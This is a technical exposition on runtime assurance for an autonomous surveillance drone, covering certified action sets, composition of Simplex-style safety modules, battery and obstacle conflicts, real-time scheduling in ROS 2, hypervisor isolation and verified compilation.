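1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

If a safety check has a 5% chance of accepting each unsafe proposal, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 40% for 10 unsafe proposals and 92% for 50. This can happen even if the planner isn't adversarial. For example, it might suggest ten headings in a blocked street, and the check might overestimate the free distance along one of them. If the check makes the same error on every proposal, the probability stays at 5%. If it is never wrong about more than one proposal at a time, the probability for 10 proposals rises to 50%.

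Wan and colleagues address this problem by certifying a whole set of actions instead of testing each proposal. Before looking at the proposals, the verified software computes a set that, with high probability, contains no unsafe action. The planner may then choose any action in the set. It can choose an unsafe action only if the set contains one, so the probability of executing an unsafe action can't exceed the probability that the set contains one, no matter how many actions the planner proposes.

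The software can build this set in two stages. It first computes all the states the drone might be in, given the sensor measurements. It then admits only actions that are safe in all of them. If the wall could be anywhere between 10.5 and 13.5 metres away, the software lets the example drone fly at up to about 7.5 m/s, the highest speed that is safe at 10.5 metres, and rejects any faster speed a planner proposes.

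If the second stage is an ordinary deterministic calculation, it adds no risk of its own. The probability of a safety violation during the flight is then at most

Γ + η

where Γ is the probability that the true state ever falls outside the estimated set, and η is the probability that the proof of the safe controller and its surroundings does not hold.

Γ has to cover all the variables and the whole flight at once. Thirteen independent estimates that are each right 95% of the time are all right only 51% of the time. Risk also accumulates over time. A ten-minute flight with ten decisions a second contains 6,000 decisions, so a designer who adds up their risks and wants a total below one in a thousand can allow each decision a risk of only about one in six million. Wan and colleagues therefore prefer estimates with a single guarantee for the whole flight.

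SOTER's takeover test already protects against repeated attempts, because it checks whether any possible command could take the drone out of Safe. Wan and colleagues treat the original Simplex as a special case of their result, with one proposal at a time and a fully known state. Their warning applies mainly to designs that check individual routes or commands against uncertain perception.

### What the sensors cannot distinguish

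No method of checking can make up for sensors that provide too little information. Imagine two situations that require different decisions. In one, a gap between two buildings is open. In the other, a sheet of glass closes it. Wan and colleagues prove that every check must satisfy

α + β + δ ≥ 1

- α is the highest acceptable probability that the check certifies an unsafe action when the glass is there.
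- β is the highest acceptable probability that it refuses to let the drone through when the gap is open.
- δ measures how well the sensors distinguish the two situations, from 0 if their data look the same to 1 if they never overlap. Statisticians call it the total variation distance.

When the gap is open, the check lets the drone through with probability at least 1 − β. Adding the glass changes the probability of any decision based on the sensor data by at most δ, so the check still lets the drone through with probability at least 1 − β − δ. With the glass in place, this probability must not exceed α, so 1 − β − δ can be at most α, which gives the bound.

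If δ is 0.1 and the designer accepts an α of 0.01, then β is at least 0.89, so the drone will refuse at least 89% of open gaps. To lower β to 0.05 with the same α, the designer would need sensors with a δ of at least 0.94. A better algorithm can't change these limits, and neither can more data from the same sensor if glass and an open gap produce identical readings. An ultrasonic sensor, which detects glass by its echo, could raise δ.

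Despite the bound, the designer can let the drone fly safely by keeping it away from places with large panes of glass, or by having it take an action that is safe whether or not there is glass, such as flying over the buildings. If no such action exists, the safe controller takes over. But the drone can't be guaranteed to fly safely through a gap where it has no means of detecting glass.

The guarantee for certified sets also assumes that the planner can send commands to the motors only through the gate, and that the safe controller has its own proof from the design stage. The estimate of the drone's state must remain valid whatever the planner does, which rules out error bounds calibrated only on one planner's flights. The theorem covers only a single gate between the planner and the motors. If separate gates control separate outputs, the designer has to recalculate the probabilities, because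 what can be inferred about the drone at one gate may depend on what another gate has allowed.

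## Combining obstacle avoidance and battery landing when they conflict

The example drone now has one RTA module that keeps it away from obstacles and another that lands it before its battery runs out. These requirements conflict if something blocks the way down, because the drone must descend to land in time but stay up to avoid the obstacle.

### One module per requirement

A designer could wrap the whole software stack in a single RTA module. Its safe controller would have to plan obstacle-free routes, fly them and land before the battery runs out, and its decision module would have to calculate reachable sets for position, velocity and charge together. On a grid with 100 points per variable, adding charge multiplies the computation by 100. The module would also have to use the same decision period for obstacles and the battery.

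Desai and colleagues therefore give each requirement its own module. One protects the route planner, one the battery and one motion control. Their composition theorem allows a designer to combine modules under two conditions:

- No two modules share an advanced controller, a safe controller or a decision module.
- No two modules publish on the same output channel.

Modules may read any input. If each module is well-formed, all their invariants hold simultaneously, and the drone stays in every module's Safe set.

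A well-formed module keeps its invariant whatever the rest of the system does. Adding specific modules only restricts what the rest of the system can do, so the invariant still holds. Desai and colleagues rely on older results about formal models of interacting programs for the details of the proof.

In their drone, a plan passes through the three modules in this order:

1. The planner module publishes a route to the next surveillance point.
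2. The battery module forwards the route or, when the charge is low, publishes a landing plan instead.
3. Motion control reads the plan that the battery module has published and sends commands to the drone.

Each module writes to its own channel, so the drone meets the theorem's second condition. This condition prevents two programs from sending contradictory commands on one channel, but two modules can still require contradictory movements because both depend on the drone's height, which neither publishes.

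### A blocked descent

Suppose the example drone is at 60 metres when its battery gauge reaches 9.86%, the threshold for landing on the spot. The battery module publishes a plan for a vertical landing, and the drone starts descending at 1.5 m/s. A crane arm has swung underneath it at a height of 30 metres. When the drone is just above the arm, motion control's decision module detects the danger and switches to the safe controller, which stops the descent and keeps the drone hovering.

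The landing plan is still active, but the drone has stopped following it and keeps using 250 W. If the gauge is right and the landing began at once, the drone can wait about 74 seconds before it no longer has enough charge to land. If the gauge reads 5 points too high and the drone has already used its look-ahead allowance, it can't wait at all. When the battery runs out, the drone falls from about 30 metres, even though both decision modules have followed their rules.

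In SOTER's case study, the landing planner had a complete map of fixed obstacles and could have planned around the arm. Desai and colleagues attribute none of their simulated crashes to a conflict between obstacle avoidance and battery landing. The proof has a gap even when the map is correct, and over a real city the map may be wrong.

### Why the battery module is not well-formed

P2a requires the drone to stay in Safe while the module's safe controller is in command. For the battery module, that controller is a planner, which publishes a landing plan but can't move the drone.

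Desai and colleagues define well-formedness for a module without restricting how its surroundings behave. For the battery module, those surroundings include the motion controller, which could therefore hover instead of following the landing plan. A full battery lasts only 19.2 minutes at 250 W, so every state in the air can lead to an empty battery. A landed drone can also run out of charge, because the motion controller could make it take off again. Without continuous charging, no state satisfies P2a, and Safe would have to be empty.

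The composition theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this battery module. Desai and colleagues state that the module is well-formed, which is true only if motion control carries out landing plans. They note that well-formedness depends on a module's surroundings and that their results also hold in more restricted surroundings. But a designer who adds restrictions must then prove that the other modules satisfy them.

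### A contract with a time limit

An assume-guarantee contract states this restriction. It lists what a module needs from the others and what it guarantees in return. For the example drone, the contracts could be:

- Motion control guarantees that the drone never hits an obstacle. It also guarantees that, after a landing order, the drone never climbs, uses at most 250 W on average and touches down within 100 seconds. It assumes that the motors have power and that a clear way down is close enough.
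- The battery module guarantees that the motors have power throughout the flight. It assumes that motion control lands the drone as stated.

The 100 seconds consist of 40 for the descent and 60 for avoiding obstacles. At 250 W, 60 seconds use 4.17 Wh, or 5.2% of the battery, so the takeover threshold rises from 9.9% to 15.1%. Other limits give other thresholds:

| Longest delay from avoidance | Added reserve | Takeover threshold |
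|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 9.9% |
| 60 seconds | 5.2 points | 15.1% |
| 5 minutes | 26.0 points | 35.9% |
| 17.3 minutes | 90.1 points | 100% |
| No limit | No sufficient reserve | None |

The power limit matters as much as the time limit. If avoidance could use 400 W for those 60 seconds, the threshold would be 18.2%.

The designer also has to justify the 60 seconds. At an airspeed of 5 m/s, the drone can fly 300 metres sideways in that time in still air, but only 120 metres against a 3 m/s headwind. The drone must have a clear way down within that distance wherever it patrols. The designer can use a map to confirm this for fixed obstacles, but not for people who keep walking under the drone, so the landing sites should be closed to the public.

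The existing motion-control module does not yet satisfy its new contract, even with no obstacle in the way. Its advanced controller could hover in open air instead of following the landing plan, and the decision module would not intervene because it checks only for collisions. After a landing order, motion control must therefore either use a verified controller that lands the drone or have its decision module check the landing deadline as well.

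The two contracts also depend on each other, since the battery module relies on motion control to land the drone, and motion control needs power. Proving each contract by simply assuming the other would be circular. The designer can avoid this by reasoning in small time steps. Both guarantees hold at take-off, and if both have held up to now, each must hold for the next step.

### Coordinated switching in a ground rover

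Phan, Yang and colleagues worked out such contracts for a small rover in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), before SOTER appeared. The rover has no map, visits a series of targets and may have to recharge on the way. Its mission-planning component chooses the destination, and its navigation component steers. Phan and colleagues argue that protecting each component independently is inadequate, because mission planning can order a return to a power station but can't ensure that the rover gets there.

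They use this proof rule for two components M₁ and M₂:

If M₁ guarantees q whenever p holds, and M₂ guarantees p unconditionally, then M₁ and M₂ together guarantee q.

For the rover, q is the property that the battery always holds enough energy to return to the last power station. The assumption p is that, during a return, navigation uses at most 1 + ε times the energy of the outward journey. Only navigation's safe controller can guarantee this, because it steers the rover back along waypoints recorded on the way out. Navigation must therefore switch to its safe controller when mission planning switches to its own. Phan and colleagues call this coordinated switching and implement it as a fixed signal from one decision module to the other.

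The contract also provides the threshold. The rover turns back when its charge B satisfies

B ≤ E + R + E′ + (1 + ε)F

Here E is the most energy the robot could use before the next decision, R is the energy for turning round, E′ is the energy for retracing the stretch travelled before that decision, and F is the energy it has used since leaving the power station. The designer can derive this without knowing how navigation works internally.

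The rover avoids the drone's conflict because a single manoeuvre, driving back the way it came, satisfies both requirements. The return trip uses a known amount of energy, and the path is free of obstacles because the rover has just driven it and nothing in its surroundings moves.

In the simulation, the rover turned back with 29.07 of its 100 units of charge and reached the power station with 0.07, so the threshold left very little charge unused. But Phan and colleagues assumed perfect sensing and steering and set ε to zero. If the return had used 1% more charge than the outward journey, the rover would have run out before reaching the station.

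A drone needs a much larger ε. With an airspeed of 5 m/s and a 3 m/s tailwind, it flies out at 8 m/s over the ground and returns against the wind at 2 m/s. The return takes four times as long and, at constant power, uses four times as much energy, so ε has to be at least 3.

Phan and colleagues also ensure that the robot visits all the targets by a deadline. To do this, the navigation component's contract limits the travel time between any two places, much as the drone's landing is limited to 100 seconds. This version requires a complete map and assumes the battery lasts the whole mission.

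Without contracts, a central decision module could choose among all combinations of advanced and safe controllers. Phan and colleagues point out that n modules have 2ⁿ combinations, each requiring its own reachability analysis over unlimited time. Ten modules would need 1,024 analyses. Contracts avoid this growth, but Phan and colleagues leave a method for finding the right ones to future work. Desai and colleagues cite the rover study and also postpone coordinated switching, which they say complicates the architecture.

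### Fixed priorities in SOTER on ROS

A simpler solution is to rank the requirements, as Shivakumar and colleagues did in their version of SOTER for the Robot Operating System (ROS). They present two simulated case studies.

In the first, a single drone explores a square area with four walls that its planner has no information about. If an upcoming waypoint is too close to a wall, the safe controller takes the drone back to the middle. Avoiding the walls is the only requirement, so no conflict can arise.

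In the second, two wheeled delivery robots visit random points among fixed obstacles. Each has three monitors, ranked by hand:

| Priority | Monitor | What the safe controller does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collision with the other robot | One robot waits until the other has reached its destination |
| 2 | Geofence, the boundary of the permitted area | The robot skips to its next destination |
| 3 | Battery | The robot drives to its charging station |

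If several monitors report danger, the robot runs the safe controller with the highest priority. SOTER's composition theorem does not cover this arrangement, because all three safe controllers steer the robot through the same program and their outputs are not disjoint.

The ranking can protect the first requirement, but the others have no guarantee while a higher-ranked safe controller is in command. Shivakumar and colleagues give no time limit for the wait, so if one robot breaks down on its way to a shared destination, the other could wait until its battery is empty. A wheeled robot would then be stranded, but a drone would fall. If the battery were ranked first, the drone would instead descend into the crane arm. Ranking the geofence above the battery could keep a drone from reaching an emergency landing site just outside the boundary.

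A fixed priority order becomes safe if each higher-ranked safe controller has a limit on how long it can keep command and how much energy it can use. The designer then adds those amounts to the battery reserve, as in the contract above. Shivakumar and colleagues describe combining the monitors' decisions as a manual step and plan to develop a systematic method.

### Looking ahead by waypoints instead of time

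In the ROS version, Δ counts upcoming waypoints instead of seconds. Checking waypoints is fast and easy to program, but it removes several parts of the original proof.

The check now examines where the plan leads instead of covering arbitrary commands, so it gives no guarantee if the advanced controller leaves the plan. If the designer counts 5 metres from a wall as far enough, a waypoint 5 metres in front of one passes. But if the example drone reaches that waypoint at 8 m/s and only then brakes, it needs 8 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 4.9 m/s. Checking only the waypoints can also miss an obstacle between two of them.

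The time between battery checks no longer has a limit. A drone flying at 8 m/s takes 2.5 seconds to travel between waypoints 20 metres apart, but if it hovers behind an obstacle, it may never reach the next waypoint, and its battery drains without another check. As Shivakumar and colleagues describe it, the battery monitor tests whether the charge is enough for the next Δ waypoints, which does not ensure that the robot can still reach its charging station afterwards.

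SOTER's safety theorem therefore does not apply, and Shivakumar and colleagues do not state a new one. A designer could restore a guarantee by testing the whole tube around each segment, adding a timer that forces a check even when the drone is waiting, and including the return to the charger in the battery test. The waypoints would still help with planning, but the guarantee would again depend on time.

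### One safe controller for both requirements

The rover's return journey suggests another solution, which is to use a single manoeuvre that satisfies every requirement. The designer can't guarantee that one exists by keeping only the states in both modules' Safe sets, because each module may rely on a different manoeuvre to stay safe from the same state. Above the crane arm, for example, the drone can avoid a collision by hovering and could save its battery by descending, but it can't do both.

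*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) defines constraints as compatible in a given state if at least one command satisfies them all. For example, if a battery filter requires a downward acceleration of at least 1 m/s² and an obstacle filter requires an upward acceleration of at least 2 m/s², a command can satisfy either constraint but not both, so they are incompatible.

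Cohen and colleagues prove that upper and lower limits on suitable quantities, such as a minimum and a maximum height, are compatible. They tested their method on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The proof does not account for limits on the commands, so it can't establish that a drone limited to 4 m/s² of acceleration has a command that works.

*Enforcing Mixed State-Input Constraints with Multiple Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Gacsi, Kiss and colleagues, 2026) does include such limits. It starts from one backup controller and one backup set, a small region that the system never leaves under that controller. The joint safe set contains every state from which this controller satisfies all the constraints until the system reaches the backup set, where it stays safe indefinitely. The proof requires all constraints to share the same controller and backup set. With separate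 ones, the argument fails for the same reason as it does above the crane arm.

Gacsi and colleagues demonstrate the method on an inverted pendulum with limits on angle, torque and power. The power limit is relevant to a drone because the drone's power depends on both its motion and its commands, and the landing contract needs such a limit. But balancing a pendulum is far simpler than landing a drone in a street.

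The example drone's shared manoeuvre could be to fly to an inspected roof 500 metres away and land. The backup set contains the states in which the drone is on the roof with its motors off. In still air the takeover threshold is 18.5%, compared with 15.1% for the contract with a 60-second delay, so the drone loses 40 seconds of patrol. But the designer has one complete manoeuvre to verify instead of two that may conflict. An unexpected obstacle on the way would still need a separate delay allowance.

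The designer can add more roofs where the drone can land. A set of states is control invariant if some command can always keep the system inside it, and *SafeSpace* (2026) uses the fact that a union of such sets is also control invariant. If the drone can safely reach either of two roofs, it only has to choose one and complete that manoeuvre. This works when each manoeuvre meets both requirements, but not when one only avoids obstacles and the other only lands the drone before its battery runs out.

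Computing the joint safe set may be too difficult, but the drone can test one trajectory at a time. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) extends the theory of gatekeeper, which attaches a safe ending to each piece of the mission. The software accepts a trajectory only if the trajectory and its ending satisfy all constraints together. The drone needs an accepted trajectory before it starts.

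Agrawal and Panagou also calculate that, compared with the best possible trajectory, the method loses at most the penalty for departing from the plan after the switch to the backup. In a formation-flight problem with obstacles and weapon zones, the method found near-optimal solutions in 1% of the time a general optimisation program needed. This is encouraging for onboard use, although the problem did not include a battery.

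*Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* explains that gatekeeper can maintain both the safety constraints and the budget for a limited resource, such as energy, for all time if the region where the robot renews that resource is also a backup set. A charging pad on which the drone can rest meets this condition, but the air above an occupied pad doesn't because the drone would have to keep hovering.

### Choosing a method for the drone

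| Method | What the designer has to provide | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | A ranking of the requirements | A higher-ranked safe controller that keeps command too long |
| Coordinated switching | A signal between decision modules and safe controllers that work together | Safe controllers whose guarantees do not fit together |
| Assume-guarantee contracts | Proven limits on time, energy and movement | A delay or power use beyond those limits |
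| One safe controller | A manoeuvre that satisfies every requirement | An obstacle or wind that the manoeuvre does not allow for |

For an emergency landing, a single safe controller is the best starting point, because avoiding obstacles and landing on low battery both depend on the same movement. The route checker can remain a separate module. Coordinated switching ensures that the verified controller flies the landing, but an unmapped obstacle can still block a verified path, so a contract should allow for delays.

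The designer also needs a rule for when the delay allowance runs out. Suppose the drone begins its landing at 15.1%, descends to 30 metres and hovers above the crane arm for the full 60 seconds. The gauge then reads about 8.1%. If that reading is 5 points too high and the drone has also used its look-ahead allowance, the remaining charge is only just enough to land from that height.

If the arm is still in the way, a fixed rule that puts obstacles first keeps the drone hovering until its battery runs out and it falls, hitting the street at about 24 m/s. A better rule then reduces the required clearance and lets the drone descend past the arm at 1.5 m/s, away from any people. The drone may scrape the arm, so once the delay limit has failed, the designer can no longer claim that the drone never touches an obstacle.

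## Writing and running the software so that the safe controller acts in time

The drone's protections are programs, and they usually share a computer with the unverified software. The proofs for these protections apply only if each program runs when it is due. SOTER's language and compiler help the designer get the switching logic right, but they can't make an ordinary operating system run the safe controller on time.

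### An RTA module in code

A SOTER program consists of topics and nodes. A topic is a named channel for one type of message, such as a waypoint with three coordinates. A node is a small program that runs at a fixed period. Each time, it reads its input topics, computes a result and publishes it on its output topics. In SOTER's style, with the bodies left out and periods in milliseconds, the example drone's protection against obstacles could look like this:

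```
topic waypoint : coord;
topic motorCommand : command;

node FastControl period 10;
subscribes position, velocity, waypoint;
publishes motorCommand; { ... }

node SafeControl period 60;
subscribes position, velocity, waypoint;
publishes motorCommand; { ... }

rtamodule Avoidance =
{ FastControl, SafeControl, 100, inSafer, couldLeaveSafe };
```

The compiler generates the decision module from the last statement, a declaration, and then translates the whole program into C code for common robotics platforms.

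Both controllers run all the time, and each has a flag that turns its output on or off. The decision module only sets these flags, turning one on and the other off in the same step. It sends no commands to the motors. The controller whose flag is off keeps computing but sends no output.

Programmers who write this logic by hand have to get it right again in every module. They might forget to block the advanced controller's commands after a takeover, so the motors receive contradictory ones. Or someone might later lengthen the safe controller's period to 200 milliseconds to save computing power, without realising that the safety proof depends on this period. SOTER's compiler would reject that change because the period would exceed Δ. Shivakumar and colleagues also keep the controllers in a separate C++ library, so programmers can replace one without changing the switching logic.

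### Testing the possible orders of events

Correct switching logic can still fail if messages arrive in an unexpected order. For example, the planner might publish a new route just as the battery module commands a landing. If motion control handles the landing command first and the route second, a badly written program might resume the patrol. Test flights may never produce that order. Three nodes due at the same instant can run in six orders, and ten such instants in a row allow about 60 million combinations.

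SOTER builds on P's tools for this problem. A P program consists of state machines that send each other messages. Each machine has its own queue and handles one message at a time. P's testing tool controls the scheduling and systematically explores the orders in which the machines could run. If it finds an error, it returns the exact sequence of choices that led to it.

Desai and colleagues describe how this works for a robot in their overview of Drona:

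1. The programmer replaces parts that the tool cannot analyse, such as a neural network or the physical world, with small abstract models. A model of motion control might simply state that the drone reaches its next waypoint without leaving a tube around the route.
2. The programmer writes the required properties as extra machines that watch the messages. One could report an error if motion control accepts a patrol route after a landing order.
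3. The tool tests each component with abstract models of the others, which leaves far fewer combinations than testing the whole system at once.
4. For components written in P, the tool also checks that the real component does nothing its model rules out.

They report that testing components separately covers orders of magnitude more behaviour than testing the whole system. At Microsoft, P helped engineers find hundreds of timing-dependent bugs in the USB drivers. It also found several critical bugs in the drone software that could have caused a crash. The driver result is stronger evidence because the overview gives neither a count nor a description of the drone bugs.

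The fourth step is impossible for a neural network, which has no P code to compare with its model. If the network lets the drone leave the tube, the test results no longer apply. In their 2017 work on model checking, Desai and colleagues therefore monitored such assumptions during flight. They used formulas in signal temporal logic, which can describe how measured quantities change over time.

These tests also miss delays. In SOTER's formal model, a node's step takes no time, and the clock cannot advance until every node that is due has run. The testing tool explores only schedules consistent with the nodes' periods, so it would not explore one in which the safe controller misses several turns in a row, which can happen on a busy computer.

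### 34 crashes in 104 hours

In their 104-hour simulation, Desai and colleagues ran the protected software together with the PX4 autopilot's own code. The simulated drone flew to randomly generated surveillance points and covered about 1,505 kilometres, at an average of about 4 m/s. It crashed 34 times, or about once every 3 hours and once every 44 kilometres.

They attribute every crash to a safe controller that ran too late after a takeover, but do not say whether the 109 takeovers they counted include the 34 crashes. They describe the takeovers as cases in which a safe controller avoided a potential failure, which suggests the crashes are additional to the 109. If so, the protection failed in 34 of 143 dangerous situations, or 24%. If the 109 include the crashes, it failed in 31%.

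SOTER's safety theorem assumes that the safe controller runs within Δ of a takeover. The crashes show that this assumption was false on the computer that ran the tests, so they do not contradict the theorem. SOTER started its nodes with operating system timers, which did not guarantee that a node would run as soon as its timer expired.

Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, but they left testing this to future work. Their explanation is plausible, though measurements of how late the safe controllers were, or a repeat of the 104 hours on a real-time system, would make it more convincing.

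### What a delay of 0.3 seconds does

The example drone's takeover distance of 11.66 metres allows 0.2 seconds before the drone starts braking. Suppose the safe controller starts 0.3 seconds later than that. In the worst case, the advanced controller accelerates towards the wall for the whole 0.5 seconds:

- The drone covers 8 × 0.5 + ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 4.5 metres and reaches 10 m/s.
- It then needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres to brake.
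- With the position error of 0.3 metres, it needs 17.3 metres in total.

The drone has only 11.66 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 6.7 m/s. Even if the advanced controller is harmless and holds the speed at 8 m/s, and the position estimate is exact, the drone still hits the wall at about 1.6 m/s.

The designer could reserve more distance. If t is the longest time before braking starts, the takeover distance at 8 m/s is

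D = 8.3 + 16t + 4t² metres

Each extra tenth of a second of delay therefore uses up roughly 2 metres. With a sensor range of 12 metres, the drone can tolerate only about 0.02 seconds of extra delay at this speed. Reserving distance for the delay also requires an upper limit on how long it can last, which the drone's computer may not guarantee.

The battery module is much less sensitive to delay. At 400 W, the robot uses about 0.04% of its battery in 0.3 seconds, so the designer should concentrate on the timing of the obstacle module.

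### Limiting the delay with priorities

To find an upper limit, the designer first determines each program's worst-case execution time, the longest it can take on the drone's processor. The longest time measured in a test is not enough, because a rarer input or a conflict over memory could make the program take longer. The worst case is particularly difficult to determine for neural networks. Graphics processors greatly reduce their average computing time, but *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) points out that these processors also make the delays highly variable.

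A real-time operating system keeps long computations from delaying urgent ones. The designer gives each program a priority, and the system interrupts a lower-priority program as soon as a higher-priority one is due. Suppose the example drone's decision module has the highest priority and needs at most 5 milliseconds, and the safe controller has the second highest and needs at most 3. The safe controller then finishes within 8 milliseconds of becoming due, however long the planner or the neural network takes. It becomes due at most 60 milliseconds after a takeover, so its command arrives within 68 milliseconds of the takeover, and the proof allows 100.

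This calculation assumes that the urgent programs never wait for a lock or other resource that a less important program holds. It also leaves out the few microseconds the system needs to switch between programs. A designer has to include both delays in the final limit.

### Timing in ROS 2

Many robots run on ROS 2, the current generation of the Robot Operating System, released in 2017 partly to support real-time programs. Despite its name, it is a layer of software between the robot's programs and an operating system, usually Linux. A designer therefore has to deal with two schedulers. The operating system decides when each ROS 2 thread runs, and a part of ROS 2 called the executor decides which function the thread runs next.

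Casini, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2*, describe how the default executor worked in releases from 2020 to 2024:

1. It collects the functions that are ready to run, at most one instance of each.
2. It runs them one after another, starting with those triggered by timers. It never interrupts a function to start another.
3. It looks for newly ready functions only when it has finished the whole batch.

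An urgent function that becomes ready just after the executor collects a batch must wait for the entire batch to finish. Suppose the example drone's decision module shares an executor with three functions that take 30, 80 and 120 milliseconds. If the module's timer expires just after the executor has collected those three, the module waits 230 milliseconds. The timer expires three times in that period, but the module runs only once. At 8 m/s, the drone flies about 1.8 metres without a check, and the condition that the decision module runs every Δ no longer holds. Giving timers priority within the batch does not help, because this timer was not ready when the batch began.

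Casini and colleagues note that using separate threads for timers can reduce the problem, though this is not always feasible in a complex system. The behaviour also changes between versions. Recent development has moved towards running functions in the order they arrive, but later releases may not keep this, so a timing analysis for one release may be wrong for the next.

Researchers have proposed replacements for the default executor. *Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) considers two standard scheduling methods, fixed priorities and earliest deadline first, which always runs the function whose deadline is nearest. Real-time engineers know how to calculate worst-case delays under both.

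*Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) makes the order in which functions run predictable instead. Lingua Franca is a programming language that gives every event a logical time and handles events in order of that time. In tests on a synthetic example and on a reference system from Autoware, an open-source project for self-driving cars, the total delay from input to output varied less than with standard ROS 2. A fixed order also makes testing more useful, because functions run in flight in the same order as in the tests. But reducing variation does not set an upper limit on the delay, so the designer still needs worst-case execution times.

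### Separating trusted and untrusted software

Priorities protect the safe controller only while the operating system works. An attacker who controls the system could change the priorities, and a faulty network could use up the memory. A separate computer for the trusted programs would prevent both problems, but its weight and power use would shorten a drone's flight.

Nesti and colleagues instead split one computer into two systems with a hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware and gives each system its own processor cores and memory. The neural network runs on the untrusted side under ordinary Linux. The safe controller and the decision module run on the trusted side, which is the only side that can control the motors. The hypervisor also divides the processor's fast memory (cache) and limits each side's use of the connection to main memory. Without these measures,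 a busy neural network could slow down the safe controller even though they run on separate cores.

They tested the design on two machines:

| | Pendulum | Rover |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Keep a pole upright on a rotating arm | Drive along a corridor without hitting anything |
| Trusted side | Erika3, a real-time operating system | Reduced Linux with ROS 2 |
| Control period | 4 ms | 100 ms |
| Safe controller | Brings the pole back to upright | Limits the speed near obstacles, then stops |
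| Longest measured time for a full cycle | 3.976 ms in 10,000 measurements | Below 100 ms in 3,000 measurements |

On the pendulum, the full cycle includes sending the state to Linux, running the network and returning its answer. The longest cycle finished only 0.024 milliseconds before the deadline, so a slightly larger network could easily miss it. The pole need not fall if that happens, because the decision module checks whether a fresh answer has arrived and treats a late one as a fault that can trigger a takeover. Each measured step on the trusted side took less than 4 microseconds. For the example drone, the most useful feature of this design is that a slow neural network causes a takeover instead of delaying the safe controller.

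When the researchers pushed the pole, the network drove it towards instability. The safe controller took over, steadied the pole and later returned control to the network. The researchers' decision module checks only the current state, not where the next command could lead. They acknowledge that guaranteeing safety requires looking one step ahead. They left this check out because timing was tight and they never saw the problem in their experiments.

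The rover's safe controller limits the speed to 1.5 m/s in the first zone around an obstacle and to 1 m/s in the second. In the third, it stops the rover until a person lets it continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe controller issued a stop command within one 100-millisecond period. They also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The safe controller limited the speed in the zones, and the rover reached its goal without stopping.

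The rover is weaker evidence for timing because its trusted side ran on Linux. It met its deadlines in the tests, but this does not guarantee that it always will. The attack changed a number through a channel that the researchers had built for that purpose, and did not try to break through the hypervisor.

The separation also made the rover harder to build and debug, because Nesti and colleagues had to assign each sensor and port to one side. The rover's trusted side needed two processor cores, while the pendulum's needed one. ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly, and the connection between the two sides took several attempts to get right. For a drone, the trusted side could run the simple lidar detector, the obstacle module and the braking controller without ROS 2. The planner and the camera networks could stay on Linux.

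### From a proved model to machine code

A safe controller that runs on time could still differ from the one in the proof. The proof uses exact real numbers, but a processor rounds them, and a compiler can introduce errors. SOTER's tools produce C code and rely on an ordinary C compiler. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) rules out many of these differences with a chain of proofs from a model of the robot to its machine code.

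Their main example is a slow ground robot driving towards an obstacle at distance d. If V is its top speed and ε is the longest time between two runs of its controller, the robot may drive on only if

d ≥ εV

Otherwise it has to stop. At 0.5 m/s with ε = 0.1 seconds, it needs 5 centimetres. The model assumes that the robot can stop instantly, which is reasonable at such speeds. For the example drone, the designer would have to add the braking distance and prove the new model. VeriPhy then works as follows:

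1. KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about physical systems, verifies that the model is safe.
2. VeriPhy generates a "sandbox", a control loop with two monitors. One compares each command from the unverified controller with the model and uses a verified fallback if the command is not allowed. The other checks whether the sensor readings agree with the model's physics.
3. VeriPhy replaces real numbers with intervals between two integers that are certain to contain the exact value. If the intervals overlap, so that the computer cannot tell whether a command is safe, the fallback takes over.
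4. CakeML, a compiler with its own proof of correctness, translates the result into machine code.

Suppose rounding leaves the drone's required distance somewhere between 11.65 and 11.67 metres, and the wall is 11.66 metres away. An ordinary program might round the requirement down and continue, while the sandbox would brake. VeriPhy's final program treats each sensor reading as exact and uses intervals only to cover rounding, so the designer has to model the position error.

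The chain still depends on some unproved parts, which Bohrer and colleagues list as the cores of the proof tools, a small parser and the software that solves arithmetic problems. They also assume that the sensor drivers return correct values and that the unverified controller cannot change the sandbox's memory. A hypervisor could protect that memory.

VeriPhy does not prove that the controller runs on time. The second monitor measures the time since the last run and reports a violation if that time exceeds ε. By then the robot has moved for too long without a check. The sandbox then ends its control loop and leaves recovery to unverified code. To make delays less likely, the program cleans up its memory after every cycle instead of at unpredictable moments.

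The sandbox also calls the unverified controller directly and waits for its output, so if a neural network hangs, the loop stops before the fallback can act. The designer can avoid this by having the call read the latest command from a shared buffer, as on the pendulum, and treating an old command as a fault. In case the sandbox itself stops, a simple timer in the motor controller can start the motor controller's own verified braking routine if no new command arrives within a fixed time. That time has to fit within the 0.2 seconds the takeover distance already allows, or the designer has to reserve more distance.

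Bohrer and colleagues tested their sandbox on ordinary robot hardware. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* summarises their later work, which extends the approach to ground robots that follow waypoints and to a wider range of models. A drone would need a more detailed model than these robots, but only the safe controller and the decision module have to go through the chain, so the neural network can stay as it is.

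## Judging whether the finished system is safe enough to fly

An assessor has to decide whether the drone's proofs and test results justify letting it fly over a city. Safety engineers organise such a decision as an assurance case, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as a hierarchy of claims. Each claim rests on smaller claims or on evidence, such as a measurement, and an argument explains why that support is enough.

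### The claims in the safety argument

The example drone's top claim is that it never hits an obstacle and always lands before its battery runs out. That claim depends on at least eight others:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Sign that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the ways the drone could hurt someone | A hazard analysis that outsiders have reviewed | A near miss that breaks no requirement |
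| The environment assumptions hold along the route | Local records of wind and obstacles, and a monitor for each assumption | A gust or an obstacle outside the assumed limits |
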